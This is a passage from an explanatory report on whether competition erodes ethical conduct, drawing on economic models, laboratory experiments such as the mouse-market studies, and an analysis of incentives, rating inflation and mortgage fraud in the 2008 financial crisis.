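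Shleifer makes similar arguments about executive pay, universities' commercial ventures, and companies that inflated their earnings during the technology bubble, when a highly valued firm could buy its rivals instead of being bought. He argues from examples and doesn't try to measure how much of any practice competition explains.

He doubts that persuasion can do much. Protesters may be able to persuade Nike, whose famous name earns it profits to spare, but a subcontractor with no profit margin can't afford to do what they ask. Yet he expects competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer. Richer people will pay more for ethical behaviour, privately and through government enforcement, and he thinks their moral views also become less tribal.

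Bartling, Valero and Weber raised consumers' incomes in a laboratory market and found that they then bought a larger share of socially responsible products. This supports Shleifer's premise that people act more ethically as they get richer. But the same premise implies that owners may act less ethically when a price war cuts their incomes, and the experiment doesn't settle whether that effect is larger than the benefit of rising incomes.

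### Why fiercer competition might change nothing

Dewatripont and Tirole found in *The Morality of Markets* (2023) that, under certain conditions, the strength of competition makes no difference to how ethically firms behave.

Suppose drivers are afraid of failing exhaust emissions tests, so on average they would pay a garage $10 more for a lenient test than for a strict one. Either test costs the garage $20 to carry out. One garage owner is as bothered by each lenient test as she would be by losing $12.

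When she has few rivals, she can sell lenient tests for $50. She would make $30 on each, but her guilt would offset $12 of that, so a lenient test is worth $18 to her. If she tests strictly and charges $40, she keeps the same customers and makes $20 on each test, so she tests strictly. When she has many rivals, the price of a lenient test falls to $35, and she can charge $25 for a strict one. A lenient test is then worth $3 to her and a strict one $5, so she is still $2 better off testing strictly.

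Fiercer competition means that a strict garage loses more customers if it doesn't offer a discount. But it also lowers the profit on each customer, so there is less to gain by giving in. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that these two effects cancel out exactly. In their model, a supplier chooses the level of ethics, *a*, at which

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

The left side is what the supplier would pay, per sale, to behave slightly better, where W′ is the good this does and α is how much the supplier cares about it. The right side contains the extra cost of behaving better, c′, and the extra discount customers want, φ′. The number of rivals does not appear on either side.

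The proof assumes that prices can move freely, that the cost of behaving decently rises in step with sales, and that owners mind harm in proportion to how much they do. An owner who is equally bothered by any amount of harm behaves differently. If tougher competition leaves her with more customers, lenience becomes more profitable while her discomfort stays the same. If it spreads customers over more garages, she has less to gain from lenience.

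The result also fails if the government fixes the price of a test. Suppose the price is $40, and the owner makes $20 on a strict test. A lenient test is worth only $8 to her, after subtracting a dollar value for her guilt. If she is lenient, she keeps all 100 of her customers, which is worth $800 to her. If the next garage is far away and strictness drives off only 20 customers, she makes $1,600 by being strict. If there are garages on every corner and strictness drives off 70, she makes only $600, so she chooses to be lenient. Since she can't compete on price, she competes on lenience. If customers prefer an ethical supplier, the same reasoning implies that competition at a fixed price improves conduct.

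Even when prices are free to move, a firm can't sell below cost for long. If lenient tests sold for $25, the owner could charge only $15 for a strict test that costs her $20, so she would have to copy her rivals or close. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when competition for such customers is intense enough, every supplier ends up close to the standard of the least scrupulous one, which they call a race to the ethical bottom. A single profit-seeking firm entering a field of non-profits can be enough to cause this. They propose sheltering non-profits from such rivals and changing how firms are owned and run, rather than weakening competition in general.

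They disagree with Shleifer mainly because they hold the owner's concern for others fixed. In the example, a lenient test bothers her as much as losing $12, however poor she becomes. Shleifer's owner would mind lenience less as her income fell, or at least pay less to avoid it. Both may be right about different firms, since a comfortable owner can ignore a drop in profits that would frighten an owner close to ruin.

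In *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2023) works out which kinds of misconduct can survive in competitive markets. In his model, markets with many small firms aren't vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to newcomers by finding a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

### Garages and hospitals

Emissions testing provides good evidence that competition can make garages more lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State, where price competition was restricted. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The study was observational, so places with many garages may differ from places with few in ways that the data don't capture. But the pattern matches what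 Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts when prices are regulated and customers want lenience, and the lost customers show why a garage with many competitors would feel pressure to pass cars.

Dewatripont and Tirole cite research by Arnould and colleagues, which found that American non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit ones gave more weight to financial results when setting managers' pay and deciding whether to replace them. Donors responded by giving less. They also cite a study of nursing homes by Gupta and colleagues, who estimated that private equity ownership raised the short-term death rate of patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, by 10 per cent, implying 20,150 lives lost over twelve years. The nursing-home study is about ownership rather than the number of competitors, but it suggests that strong pressure for profit can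 do serious harm even if competition hasn't increased.

### A mouse or ten euros

None of this requires anyone's values to change, but Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested whether trading itself makes people care less about harm to others. Participants in Bonn chose between receiving money and saving the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. The choices were real, and participants saw a video of mice dying in gas. The laboratory would otherwise have killed the mice as surplus, so the experiment saved many of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.

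Among people who decided alone, 46 per cent took €10 and let the mouse die. In a two-person market, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. There, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the price of a mouse's life fell much further. When Falk and Szech ran comparable tests with a morally neutral product, deciding in a market rather than alone made little difference.

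The study attracted wide press coverage and some sharp criticism. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) objected that Falk and Szech had labelled their treatments the wrong way round. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces a fixed price and decides alone, much like the people offered €10 for a mouse. Shoppers rarely haggle with a stranger over a sum both know, as people did in the market treatment. The point is fair for shops, but someone who decides alone at a fixed price has no rivals either, so relabelling the treatments doesn't tell us much about competition.

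Breyer and Weimann's stronger point is that about the same share of mice died in both settings, 46 per cent when people decided alone and 48 per cent in the two-person market. Falk and Szech replied that only 21 per cent should have died in the market if people's values had stayed the same, because a deal needs two willing people and 46 per cent of 46 per cent is 21 per cent. Breyer and Weimann answered that a deal doesn't need two people who would each accept €10. Someone who wants €14 can trade with someone who will take €5, since the two demands add up to less than €20. The expected share should include all such pairs, so 21 per cent is too low.

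Breyer and Weimann also complained that Falk and Szech had changed several things at once. People who decided alone did so once, while people in the market played ten rounds, one of which counted. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. It replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Participants could take up to 20 francs for themselves, but then the patient got nothing. Some decided in a market and some outside one, and within each group some decided once and others ten times. The table gives the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

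| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a market | 41% | 69% |
| In a market | 42% | 75% |

The top left and bottom right figures reproduce Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But most of the rise between them comes from playing ten rounds, and the small differences between the rows could easily be chance. The rise is partly due to scoring, because both teams scored the ten-round games by the lowest price a person accepted in any round, which gave people ten chances to slip. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's middle price instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57 per cent both in and out of the market. About 40 per cent of the people who made repeated decisions outside the market never changed their price. Many of the others seem to have been generous in some rounds and selfish in others, perhaps because they felt that a good deed in one round entitled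 them to a lapse in another.

### Markets with a decent option

In the mouse market, every trade killed a mouse. Real buyers can often pay more for a less harmful product, and *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013) studied a market that gave them that option. Six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders played 24 rounds. Each product was worth 50 points to a buyer. Sellers could make a harmless version for 10 points or a harmful version for nothing, but each sale of the harmful version took 60 points from a bystander. If everyone cared only about their own earnings, only the harmful version would sell, at a price of zero.

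Of the products sold, 44 per cent were harmless, and that share held steady over time. By the final rounds, buyers paid about 5 points more for harmless products, so buyers and sellers split the extra production cost roughly equally. Bartling and Weber then raised the number of sellers to eight. Prices fell, but the harmless share rose to 54 per cent, though that rise was small enough to be due to chance. Lower prices may have left buyers with more money to spend on avoiding harm to the bystander, which would fit Shleifer's long-run argument.

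They also tried hiding which products did harm. When buyers could find out by clicking a button, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the information cost one point, only 42 per cent of buyers paid for it, and those who didn't mostly bought harmful products. In both cases, harmless products still made up about 40 per cent of purchases.

These results are encouraging for defenders of markets only up to a point, because more than half of all purchases still took 60 points from a bystander to save the traders 10. People who faced the same choices outside a market were slightly kinder. This gap also appears in the fuller version of the study, which Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) ran in China as well as Switzerland. Participants in the two countries showed similar concern for others outside the market, but harmful products were significantly more common in the Chinese markets. General kindness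 therefore doesn't explain the difference between the countries, but people in each may have different ideas about what is acceptable in business.

### Being one of many

People tempted to do harm for money often have another excuse, which is that somebody else will do it anyway. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, used this *replacement excuse* to defend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, saying that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place if it withdrew. Whether the excuse affects behaviour is a separate question from whether it is morally sound.

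*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested how 252 people behaved when their own choice might not decide the outcome. Some people chose alone between taking €10 and saving the life of one mouse. Others were in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Each member could take or refuse €10 without knowing what the others chose, and all eight mice died if anyone took the money. Refusing would save the mice only if the other seven members also refused. Significantly more people took the money in groups than alone, and people were more likely to take it the less they believed their own choice would matter.

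Every mouse in the group condition died. Under the rules, the mice died if even one of a group's eight members took the money. In the earlier mouse study, 54 per cent of people who decided alone refused it. If the group members had refused just as often, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54⁸, or about 0.7 per cent. So nearly all the mice would have died under this rule even if being in a group had not changed anyone's behaviour.

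In another version, people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity for children with cancer. Groups again behaved more selfishly than individuals. When members chose in turn and could see that someone before them had already taken the money, almost nobody refused it. People who repeated the experiment became more selfish in groups but not, on average, when they decided alone. Being overruled by a single selfish person may have taught them that refusing was useless.

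### Forty-five experiments on one question

Each of these experiments measures one kind of harm in one kind of market, and a different design might give a different answer. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), the best single test so far of whether competition affects moral behaviour, also examined how much the design matters. The organisers invited research teams around the world to design an online experiment on the question. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, the organisers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered a working experiment. In January 2022 the organisers randomly assigned each of 18,123 participants to one of the 45 designs, and to either a competitive or a non-competitive version of it. They published their analysis plan in advance and included every result, which prevented selective reporting.

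The designs varied widely. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each correct answer they reported. In the competitive version, they got another 70 pence if they reported more than a rival. Inflated scores counted as immoral behaviour. In another design, the best of 25 people at a dull task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, people competed only for symbolic medals, then decided whether to add to or reduce other people's money.

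Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an average effect of *d* = −0.086 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, and this is less than half of that. If behaviour follows a bell curve and we pick at random one person who competed and one who didn't, the competitor will behave worse about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

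The effect of competition also varied widely between designs. Seven of the 45 designs showed worse behaviour under competition, two showed better behaviour, and 36 showed no clear difference. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten reasonable designs. A single experiment, including the one with the mice, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

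Before the data came in, the teams rated the quality of one another's designs. The better-rated half showed no clear effect of competition, while the other half showed some evidence of harm. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that competition has no effect. Half the data can easily miss an effect this small, and the ratings didn't reliably predict the results across all 45 designs. In four designs, people also dropped out at different rates in the two versions, and without those designs the average effect shrinks to −0.066.

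Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the 26 designs in which bad behaviour helped people win and the 19 in which it didn't. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that incentives explain misconduct, although there were too few designs to detect a modest difference. The stakes were also tiny. Participants competed online with strangers for a few minutes, and none stood to lose a business or a job.

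In Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?*, a member of one of the 45 teams describes a possible explanation for the small average. That team had pairs of people compete in a number-guessing game and then play a separate game that tested their honesty. The losers became more dishonest, with an effect of −0.34, while the winners didn't change. The team found this while exploring its data and nobody has replicated it yet, so the result is tentative. If it holds up, falling behind may corrupt people more than competing does.

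### Societies that trade

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show how a lifetime of buying and selling affects people. Comparisons between societies give some idea, and they mostly link markets with better behaviour. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010), whose work Bartling and Weber discuss, had people in many small communities play games about sharing money. Communities that bought more of their food, rather than producing it, divided the money more equally.

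In *Market Exposure and Human Morality*, Benjamin Enke (2023) studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. Societies that used money and traded with other communities put more emphasis in their stories on helping others, trust, and moral rules that apply to everyone. Fair-minded societies might find it easier to trade, so Enke also compared neighbouring societies and used their distance from historical trade routes, which is less likely to depend on their morals. The results suggest that trade caused part of the difference. However, folklore records what people admired, and they may have behaved differently when they traded.

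Neither study measures how fierce competition was. A village can buy most of its food from a few familiar traders who are under no pressure to cheat. Regular trade may teach people to deal fairly with strangers while a price war still pushes some traders to cut corners.

### Bad outcomes without worse people

The experiments provide little evidence that competition corrupts people's characters, at least quickly. But a multipolar trap can arise without such corruption. The laboratory markets also left out selection. In Bartling and Weber's market, a seller who offered only harmless products and found no buyer kept 100 points and came back for the next round. A real shoe factory that found no buyers would close, leaving the market to less scrupulous rivals. This is how the clothing industry in the earlier example came to consist mostly of low payers, although none of its owners changed their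 policy.

Payoffs can also turn a small amount of misconduct into a large amount of harm. In a hypothetical town with nine strict garages and one lenient one, a driver whose dirty car fails at one garage can pay for another test elsewhere, and word gets round about where to go. Nearly every dirty car soon has a pass, just as every mouse in a group of eight died if one person took the money. This happens before any strict owner becomes lenient, and while the ten owners are still very honest on average. The strict owners are also losing customers and income, which is the pressure that Shleifer described, so some of them may eventually become lenient too.

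## Was the 2008 financial crisis caused by fraud, error or incentives?

One weakness of American mortgage lending in the early 2000s was that lenders chose the people who valued the houses, and banks chose the agencies that graded the investments built from the mortgages, much as a driver who needs an emissions pass can choose which garage to pay for the test. House prices across twenty large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30 per cent by the end of 2011, according to Cheng, Raina and Xiong's *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014). The mortgage investments collapsed in value. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and credit markets froze. By January 2011, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress had set up to explain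 the crisis.

### From the household to the investor

When a household wanted a mortgage, a broker often found the loan, a lender supplied the money, and an appraiser estimated what the house was worth. The lender then sold the loan to an investment bank, which pooled it with many others and sold investors the right to the repayments. These investments were called *mortgage-backed securities*. Those without a government agency's guarantee grew from $1 trillion in 2003 to $2.7 trillion in 2007, according to *Ten Years of Evidence*, Griffin's (2020) review of research on the crisis.

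Many of the loans were *subprime*, meaning the borrowers had weak credit records. Banks turned most of them into investments rated AAA, the highest grade, by pooling the loans and dividing each pool into slices. Suppose a pool contains $100 million of loans, and the bottom slice of $15 million takes the first losses. Investors in the top $85 million then lose nothing unless the pool loses more than $15 million. This is a sensible way to share risk if somebody has estimated the likely losses honestly.

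The lower slices were harder to sell, so banks pooled those too and sliced the pool again to make a *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO. Suppose each of ten lower slices has a one in ten chance of failing, and the top slice of the new pool loses money only if at least four of them fail. That happens about 1.3 per cent of the time if they fail independently, and 10 per cent of the time if they all fail together. All the slices depended on American house prices, yet the rating agencies assumed they would fail almost independently. Griffin puts the average correlation the agencies assumed at about 0.01, on a scale where 1 means that the slices always fail together.

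| Link | How it gained | Why its choice could look reasonable | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | A home, and a profit if prices rose | Prices had risen for years, so it expected to sell or refinance | The household, and neighbours whose homes lost value |
| Broker and lender | Fees for making loans, often higher for expensive ones | A bank was waiting to buy the loans | The borrower, and whoever held the loan later |
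| Appraiser | A fee for each valuation a lender ordered | A low valuation could cost the appraiser the next job | Whoever relied on the valuation |
| Investment bank | Profit on each security it sold | Investors wanted AAA securities, and rivals would supply them | Investors, then the bank itself and taxpayers |
| Rating agency | A fee from the bank whose security it rated | The bank could take its business to another agency | Investors who trusted the rating |
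| Investor | A slightly higher return than on other AAA investments | The rating said the investment was safe | Savers, pensioners and shareholders |

Appraisers could help lenders sell risky loans by slightly overvaluing houses. Suppose a family wants to borrow $200,000 for a house worth $190,000. Most banks promised investors that no loan in a pool exceeded the value of the house, so the lender can't honestly sell this one. An appraisal of $210,000 solves the problem for everyone involved in the sale. In one study that Griffin cites, 45 per cent of valuations exactly matched the price the buyer had agreed to pay. Another found that appraisers whose valuations were below that price got less repeat business. More than 11,000 appraisers signed a petition asking for changes to an industry in which lenders could pressure them. They were probably telling the truth about the pressure, since they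 were asking for a rule that would bind them as well as their competitors.

Investors who bought mortgage securities could not see any of this, which made mortgages another case of hidden quality, like used cars. The extra return on the securities was only about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and it was no higher on pools with more misreported loans. According to the Commission, everyone from the house speculators to the banks believed they could pass the risk to the next in line at a moment's notice. They were wrong, and banks took some of the largest losses.

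### "You've got to get up and dance"

Charles Prince, then chief executive of Citigroup, gave the best-known description of the pressure on bankers. He told the *Financial Times* in July 2007 that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He added, "We're still dancing." A bank that stopped lending too early would lose fees to rivals that continued, and its chief executive would have to explain the loss to shareholders who did not yet see a crisis.

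Time, which reprinted the remark that day, makes clear that Prince was talking about Citigroup's loans to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money. People usually quote him as if he had meant mortgages. He also said that so much money was available that trouble in subprime mortgages wouldn't end the lending boom. Less than a month later, the Mail & Guardian's *Bubble, bubble, toil and trouble* (2007) noted that the dancing had already stopped.

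The remark is good evidence that a leading banker felt he had to keep up with his rivals, and fairly good evidence that he misjudged the danger. Evans (2010), in *Then and now*, set it beside Prince's testimony of April 2010, in which he said he was deeply sorry that Citigroup's management, starting with himself, "was not more prescient". Prince also told the Commission that owning billions of dollars' worth of highly rated mortgage securities would not "have excited my attention". An executive has an obvious interest in blaming pressure from rivals, or his own lack of foresight, rather than his choices. To find out whether competition lowered standards, we need evidence of what people did.

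### Competition between rating agencies

A rating agency that inflates its grades can win business now but may lose its reputation later. Suppose inflating ratings would bring an agency an extra $40 million this year, with an even chance of exposure that would cost it $100 million in future profits. The expected loss is $50 million, so honest rating is more profitable. If a new rival halves those future profits, the expected loss falls to $25 million and inflating becomes more profitable. Honest rating would still be more profitable if the rival also halved the immediate gain, much as two effects of competition cancelled out in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. But the immediate gain may not fall, because clients who dislike an honest grade can now go to the rival.

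*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this on the ratings of American companies and their bonds from 1995 to 2006. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), had long dominated the business. A third, Fitch, then grew from issuing fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew much more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare what Moody's and S&P did in industries where Fitch grew a lot with what they did where it grew little.

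Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the older agencies rated about one company in five one step higher. With stricter controls, the estimate fell to one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. Companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was large. Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries that Fitch entered as elsewhere, which suggests that defaults there were not simply harder to predict.

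Becker and Milbourn's finding is contested. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between ratings and Fitch's share of the corporate bond market after they allowed for hidden differences between industries that might affect both. Becker and Milbourn themselves warn that their result has limited bearing on 2008, because Fitch was already a large player in mortgage securities and its share there didn't change in the same way.

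CDOs provide more direct evidence. Griffin and two colleagues found that Moody's and S&P used very different models but agreed on AAA ratings 93 per cent of the time. When one agency's model produced an AA and its rival's produced an AAA, the first agency often raised its grade to match. The securities with these adjustments later did worse. When the crisis forced the agencies to downgrade, they went back to their models and dropped the adjustments. Without them, according to related work by Griffin, AAA ratings would have been BBB, several grades lower. S&P's surveillance staff, who monitored old deals and had less reason to please clients, also made harsher assumptions than the staff who rated new ones.

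Ratings can become inflated even if every agency is honest. In *rating shopping*, the seller of a security consults several agencies and publishes only the best result. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives an AAA to one in ten of the securities that don't deserve it. If the seller of such a security asks three agencies whose mistakes are unrelated, it will get at least one AAA about 27 per cent of the time. Shopping doesn't work well for ordinary corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of them whether or not the company pays. But a bank selling a mortgage security could withhold the details from an agency whose rating it didn't want.

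In an October 2007 email to his board, Raymond McDaniel, the head of Moody's, wrote that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality" by giving the work to whichever agency demands the least protection against losses for the top grade. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes another line, that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". McDaniel was writing after the market had turned, when he had reason to blame it. Still, the email fits the evidence on the adjustments, and he is unlikely to have expected it to reassure his board.

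Sellers still have reasons to shop among rating agencies for generous grades. In 2020 Griffin saw similar conflicts of interest in securities built from company loans and commercial mortgages. Smaller agencies, including DBRS Morningstar and Kroll, have since gained a prominent share of the market for rating mortgage securities. Sellers now have more agencies to choose from, though this alone doesn't mean the smaller agencies' grades are too generous.

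### Competition between lenders

Lenders faced a similar choice whenever a doubtful borrower applied. In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Laeven and Igan (2008) compared areas of the United States and found that standards fell further where credit and house prices were growing faster and where lenders sold on more of their loans. Existing banks also became less strict when large new lenders entered their area. In a later version of the paper, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven report that where demand for loans grew fastest, lenders turned down relatively fewer applicants and paid less attention to the size of the loan relative to the applicant's income.

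We would expect this if cautious banks were afraid of losing customers. But newcomers may have chosen places where the existing banks were about to relax their lending standards anyway. The studies try to account for such differences between areas, and the later version still finds an effect of demand after controlling for house prices and the sale of loans.

Selection also made lending worse. Griffin and a colleague found that the lenders with the most misreported loans gained market share fastest until 2006, when early defaults brought them down. Their growth would have made the average loan worse even if no honest lender had changed its practices, just as the clothing industry in the earlier example filled up with low-paying companies. Among the managers who assembled CDOs, those who accepted the worst slices likewise got more work from the banks afterwards.

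A trial programme in parts of Chicago changed the rules for lenders to curb *predatory lending*, the practice of pushing borrowers into loans that harm them. Lending by the firms covered by the programme fell by 61 per cent, and many of them left the area. Griffin takes this as a sign that they couldn't make money there without preying on borrowers. The cost of complying may explain some of the fall, but the lenders clearly responded to the new rules, as the incentive explanation predicts.

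### Did mortgage professionals see the crash coming?

If the bankers believed that house prices would keep rising, then much of the crisis was a mistake. Asking them afterwards would be of little use, so Cheng and colleagues looked at what they did with their own homes, where they would lose their own money if they guessed wrong.

The study sampled 400 people who worked in mortgage securitisation, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of an industry conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. It compared them with 400 financial analysts who followed large companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. Public records showed which homes each person bought and sold between 2000 and 2010. Anyone who expected a crash had good reason to sell a home between 2004 and 2006, or at least to avoid buying another.

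The securitisation staff did neither. In 2005 they sold 2.4 homes without replacing them for every 100 homeowners, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. That year they also bought 12.1 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers, though only the purchase difference from the analysts was statistically significant. They were especially keen buyers in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger than in New York. Over the whole period, their housing investments did significantly worse than the other two groups'.

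Large bonuses might explain the purchases. The average income that securitisation staff reported when buying a home rose by 37 per cent between the early 2000s and the boom, more than twice the rise for the analysts. But anyone who knew that the boom was about to end would have known that the bonuses would end with it, and the securitisation staff showed little sign of buying more cautiously relative to their incomes. They also sold many of the new homes between 2007 and 2009, which suggests that they had expected the money to last.

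Griffin objects that most people in the sample were too junior to see how much fraud there was across the market, and that some worked on loans other than mortgages. Cheng and colleagues had tried to exclude the people who worked on other loans, and they chose middle managers because these managers priced the securities. Griffin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that well-paid people may buy a house they want even in a bubble, or believe that their own neighbourhood will escape. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their subjects weren't subprime borrowers and may have hedged in ways that property records don't show.

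Evidence about senior bank executives is similar. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, cited by Griffin, found that bank chief executives did not sell their shares before the crisis and lost an average of $30 million each on them. However, another study found that insiders at banks with more exposure to property sold more shares in 2006.

A banker could also know that many loans were bad without expecting a national collapse. If house prices keep rising, a borrower who can't pay can sell the house and repay the loan, and nobody finds out that the income on the form was inflated. Cheng and colleagues' evidence is about whether people expected the crash, so it can't show whether they knew the paperwork was false.

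### How much of the paperwork was false?

Fraud caused much of the 2008 financial crisis. According to UT Austin's *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020), Griffin's review covered more than 80 papers and the legal settlements that 11 banks reached with the US Department of Justice. The review found that 48.8 per cent of loans in mortgage securities without a government guarantee had at least one of three defects: an inflated appraisal, an undisclosed second loan on the house, or a false promise by the borrower to live there.

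Undisclosed second loans affected roughly 10 per cent of mortgages and false promises about occupancy about 7 per cent, so most of the 48.8 per cent must come from suspect appraisals, which researchers identified by comparing each valuation with a computer's estimate. This is a reasonable way to detect bias across thousands of houses, but it doesn't prove that anyone lied about a particular one. On the other hand, the figure leaves out exaggerated incomes and savings, which were also common, so Griffin regards it as a minimum.

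The second loans are better evidence of deliberate deception. In two-thirds of these cases, the same lender had made both loans, so it must have had the missing information in its own files. Such loans were also 70 to 97 per cent more likely to default. False promises about occupancy, by contrast, didn't cluster at particular lenders, which suggests that borrowers were mainly responsible for them.

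Investment banks paid outside firms to check samples of loans, and the reports showed that many loans broke the banks' own rules. The banks admitted in their settlements that they often put those loans into the pools anyway. They also checked only small samples and did not apply what they learned to the rest of the pool. Griffin adds that they seem to have used the reports to bargain for lower prices from lenders without warning investors. The settlements total at least $137 billion, but a bank may settle to avoid a trial, so the total is weaker evidence than these detailed admissions, which came from the banks' own documents.

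It is less certain whether fraud caused the crash. In postcode areas where the most dubious lenders had a large share of the market, house prices rose 60.9 per cent between 2003 and 2006, then fell 32.5 per cent by 2010. Where those lenders had a small share, prices rose 25.9 per cent and fell 5.4 per cent. Dubious lenders may have inflated prices by lending to people who couldn't repay. They may also have gone where speculators were already driving prices up, although Griffin and his colleagues found that measures of speculation didn't explain both the boom and the bust. Griffin concedes that most of this research cannot establish causation. He also declares a stake, since he owns one firm that has advised the Department of Justice on such cases and another that is a party to litigation against banks.

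Even in Griffin's account, error may explain much of the banks' losses. Many banks had bet against the lower slices of mortgage pools while holding AAA slices, which they planned to sell once the bets paid off. The market fell faster than they expected, and the AAA slices lost value before the banks could sell them. So the banks may have known that they were selling poor loans and still have badly misjudged their own risk.

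### What the Commission decided

In January 2011, the Commission's majority concluded that the crisis was "avoidable". There had been plenty of warnings about risky loans, unsustainable house prices and predatory lending. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had the power to set standards for mortgages and didn't use it. That finding is compatible with the incentive explanation. A lender that tightened its standards alone would have lost customers to the others, whereas a rule from the Federal Reserve could have tightened standards for many lenders at once.

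Regulators also had weak incentives to be strict. The Commission found that financial firms could choose between supervisors, which led to "a race to the weakest supervisor". It also found that the industry played a key part in weakening the rules through lobbying and campaign contributions. Firms that helped remove limits on the whole industry can't easily claim afterwards that they were waiting for such limits, though some may have opposed particular rules in good faith.

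The majority called it simplistic to blame the crisis on greed and hubris, and said that a crisis this large could not be "the work of a few bad actors". But it also rejected the idea that everyone was at fault, since many firms had stayed out of the worst excesses. It placed special responsibility on regulators and on the heads of the companies that failed. Executives at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, had recognised that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences" but continued to make them.

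Only the six members appointed by Democrats supported the report. Three Republican appointees, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes in a joint dissent. According to the R Street Institute (2018), they held that many causes interacted and that the blame was widely shared. Peter Wallison, the fourth Republican appointee, dissented separately and put much of the blame on government housing policies, as HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* reported.

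The majority had looked into housing policy and thought it a minor cause. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages, had followed Wall Street into risky loans rather than leading the way. Borrowers with similar credit scores were far less likely to fall behind on loans that these two companies had bought or guaranteed than on loans that other firms had securitised. The majority also considered a law that requires banks to serve the neighbourhoods where they take deposits. Loans that banks made there under the law were half as likely to default as similar loans in the same neighbourhoods from independent lenders it didn't cover. These comparisons count against Wallison's view that housing policy was the main cause, though they don't show that it had no effect.

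### How much of the crisis had no villain?

The crisis partly fits the description of harm that nobody intends. Nobody in the chain seems to have wanted house prices to collapse, and the collapse destroyed some of the firms that had done most to cause it. Many of the smaller decisions that contributed to the crisis also fit, such as when an investor bought an AAA security or a bank clerk approved a loan under rules that had become too loose. The appraisers who signed the petition were in a position close to that of the fish farmers, since the honest ones lost work to colleagues who gave lenders the valuations they wanted.

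The misreported loans don't fit the pattern of harm that nobody intends. Someone who hides a second mortgage from investors, or sells them loans that have failed an inspection, knows the investors would object. Concealment is one sign that distinguishes malice from incentives, and here it came before the harm. These people may not have intended a crisis, but they knowingly exposed others to losses for money, which is malice as this report uses the word.

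Incentives still help explain why so many banks misreported at once. Misreporting appeared at all the major investment banks that sold these securities, and securities from the most reputable banks performed worse than those from less reputable ones. Griffin and his colleagues also found that employees who had signed the documents for fraudulent deals kept their jobs and were promoted at about the same rate as others in the business. This was probably because they had done what their superiors wanted, so replacing a few of them would have changed little.

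But some people still had a choice despite the pressure. Lenders in the same market differed widely in how much they misreported, as did individual appraisers and loan officers. Honest lenders lost business to the worst offenders for about three years, until the offenders were hurt by defaults. Three bad years might put a small firm with no savings out of business, but a large investment bank could have afforded to sell fewer securities, or at least to tell investors which loans had failed the checks.

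## Why do schools and universities do things that few of their staff think good for students?

Most schools and universities don't seek a profit, and many people work in them because they care about students. Yet American teachers have drilled children for tests and sometimes secretly changed their answers. Parents have spent ever more hours preparing children for college admissions, and professors have given most of their students an A while complaining that an A no longer means much. The harm in schools comes mostly from using test scores as a proxy for learning. In admissions, it comes from positional competition for a limited number of places. Grades lose their meaning because each professor who grades generously helps their own students and slightly harms everyone else's.

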